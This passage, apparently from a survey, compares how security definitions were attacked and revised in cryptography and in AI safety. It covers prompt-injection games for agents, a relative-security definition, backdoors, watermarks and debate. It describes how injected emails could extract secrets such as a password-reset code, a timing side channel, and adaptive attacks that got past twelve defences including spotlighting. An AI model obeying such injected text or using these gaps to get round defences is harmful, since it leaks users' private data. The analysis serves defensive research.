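*AgentSecBench* (2026) defines three games. In the prompt injection game, the challenger flips a coin and gives the model either a harmless document or one containing an injected instruction to output a secret random string. The attacker succeeds if the string appears in the output. The other two games cover leaks of another customer's records and tampering with tool results. In all three, the attacker controls only what the model reads, not the model or its instructions. Using a random string makes success unambiguous, but outputting it is only a proxy for the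 actions that users worry about.

The game from Villa and colleagues is much broader. Its test for acceptable responses can combine helpfulness and harmlessness, so both refusals and dangerous answers can fail. The attacker's advantage is the failure rate under attack minus the failure rate without one. If a system fails 5% of the time normally and 25% under attack, the advantage is 0.20. Attackers may have any of several powers, such as seeing the weights, adding training data or inserting text into the prompt.

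Villa and colleagues suggest splitting the test in two, so that one model proposes a response and another checks it for the remaining requirement. They sketch a proof that the combination is secure if both parts are. But the system returns nothing when the checker rejects a response, so an attacker who can trigger rejections makes it useless unless the test accepts empty replies. If it does, a system that never answers would pass.

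They also argue that protecting every training example conflicts with usefulness. In their privacy game, the attacker chooses all but one of the training examples, offers two candidates for the last one, and guesses from the trained model which candidate was used. They show that a classifier that always defeats this attacker can't learn to tell cats from dogs. Differential privacy avoids the conflict by allowing a limited amount of leakage.

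*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) starts from noninterference, an older security definition. For an agent, it requires that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's private data. That would rule out an assistant that replies to meeting requests with the user's free times, even though the user asked for this.

Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same controls, but whose model never obeys text from outsiders. The agent is relatively secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the reference agent. If an email says "send your calendar" and the assistant obeys, that isn't a leak, because an ordinary meeting request would have got the same reply from the reference agent. It is a leak if the email also extracts a password-reset code, since no email would make the reference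 agent send that.

Dongol used a computer to check proofs about 25 small example agents. According to one theorem, any plan is secure if the agent permanently loses every tool an injection could misuse when it first reads outside text. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the time at which the model obeys is fixed in advance. In another example, the user approves the exact wording of each reply. This is secure against an attacker who sees only the messages, but not against one who also sees their timing. An injected attempt to send a secret goes through only if the secret happens to match the approved reply, and then the reply arrives one step early. Attackers similarly exploited the power consumption of smart cards, a signal that the definition had left out.

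Relative security also has gaps. An agent that blocks every tool call trivially satisfies the definition, so a separate test must check that the agent still does its job. The definition covers leaks but not harmful actions that leak nothing. It also requires a plan fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted, which excludes agents whose model chooses each step as it goes.

### The cases compared

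The last column gives the time from the first version to the replacement.

| First version | Attack or objection | Where it landed | Replacement | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption against eavesdroppers, 1984 | Attackers can have messages decrypted | Definition | Game with decryption requests | 6–7 |
| Differential privacy, 2006 | Audits found leaks in programs | Construction | Corrected programs, same definition | None needed |
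| Debate with unlimited debaters, 2018 | Obfuscated arguments | Definition | Debaters with limited computation | 5 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2021 | Counterexamples, including those from the prize contest | Construction (training strategies) | None, as no formal definition exists | – |
| Undetectable backdoors, 2022 | Outsiders could outperform the key holder | Definition | Added measure of backdoor strength | 4 |
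| Unremovable watermarks, 2023 | Random walk through equally good outputs | Definition | Limits on the attacker's changes | 1–3 |
| Pseudorandom codes for watermarks, 2024 | Detection in about 2²² operations | Parameters and key generation | Larger parameters, safer keys, same definition | 1–2 |
| Limits on output filters, 2025 | The proof invents its own standard of harm | Definition | None agreed | – |
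| Stability in debate, 2025 | Error in the main theorem | Definition | Limits on overall probabilities | 1 |
| Noninterference, applied to agents | Forbids disclosures that users want | Definition | Relative security | – |

Researchers have therefore attacked the definitions as well as the schemes, most directly in the dispute over output filters. Villa and colleagues object that the harmful model in Ball and colleagues' proof in effect sends a secret message to the standard of harm constructed alongside it, so that answers to innocent prompts count as harmful. Under Villa and colleagues' definition, such a system would fail even without an attacker.

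Only the objection to debate came from watching people use the system. This alone doesn't distinguish AI from cryptography, where theorists also strengthened the definition first. But Bleichenbacher's attack then pushed practitioners to adopt the stronger definition, and nothing comparable has yet happened with the definitions of backdoors, debate or agents.

### What explains the differences?

Definitions can improve even where researchers can't state the harm formally, as they did for debate, although counterexamples have not yet produced a definition for eliciting latent knowledge. Nobody has a formal account of good human judgment, but the theory of debate treats it as a black box that answers questions, so researchers could revise everything around it. The test of acceptable responses in Villa and colleagues' game is a similar device. The limit that Li and colleagues proved shows the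 drawback of this approach, which is that progress eventually depends on what is inside the box.

It matters more whether people can agree that a break has occurred. An attacker who detects a watermark has clearly won the game, so Wang and colleagues' attacks led directly to new parameters. By contrast, Choudhary and colleagues disagree with Eggen and colleagues about whether a noisy network is a fair stand-in for a clean one, and no experiment with an examiner can settle that.

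It also matters whether people designed the object or training produced it. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that cryptography normally depends on careful design, and that small changes to an implementation can make it insecure. When an attack on a designed scheme succeeds, the designers can usually find the responsible step and change it, as with the shortcut for generating watermark keys. The distinction isn't absolute, because Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor sits in a random first layer, an ordinary machine-learning component that turns out to contain a hard lattice problem.

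Dongol avoids the difficulty by letting the attacker choose how the model misbehaves, within limits, so that the proofs depend mainly on the designed controls around it. Defences such as spotlighting, which rely on the model's good behaviour, then don't count. Spotlighting marks outside text to stop the model from obeying it, but a worst-case model can treat marked text exactly like unmarked text. Spotlighting is secure if the model ignores instructions in marked text, but the proof can't establish that it does.

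The remaining explanation is that cryptographers can compare results. They can rank attacks by the number of operations each one takes, whoever found it. Privacy audits also produce a number that anyone can compare with the claimed ε. Javier Rando and others argued in 2025 that adversarial problems in machine learning are becoming harder to define and evaluate. Prompt injection supports their view, because a defence's score depends on which attacks the testers tried. Dongol cites work by Nasr and others in which attacks adapted to the defence got past twelve recent defences, including spotlighting, against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules). *AgentSecBench* measures all its games in the same way, but a low score shows only that the attacks it included failed. Dongol replaces benchmarks with proofs, which so far cover only small models of agents.

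The definitions' age could also explain some of the pattern. Cryptographers took seven years to reach the full chosen-ciphertext definition, and most of the AI definitions in the table are younger than that. The definition of stability was corrected faster, in about a year, but specialists in complexity theory corrected it. A definition that few people study may keep its mistakes for much longer.
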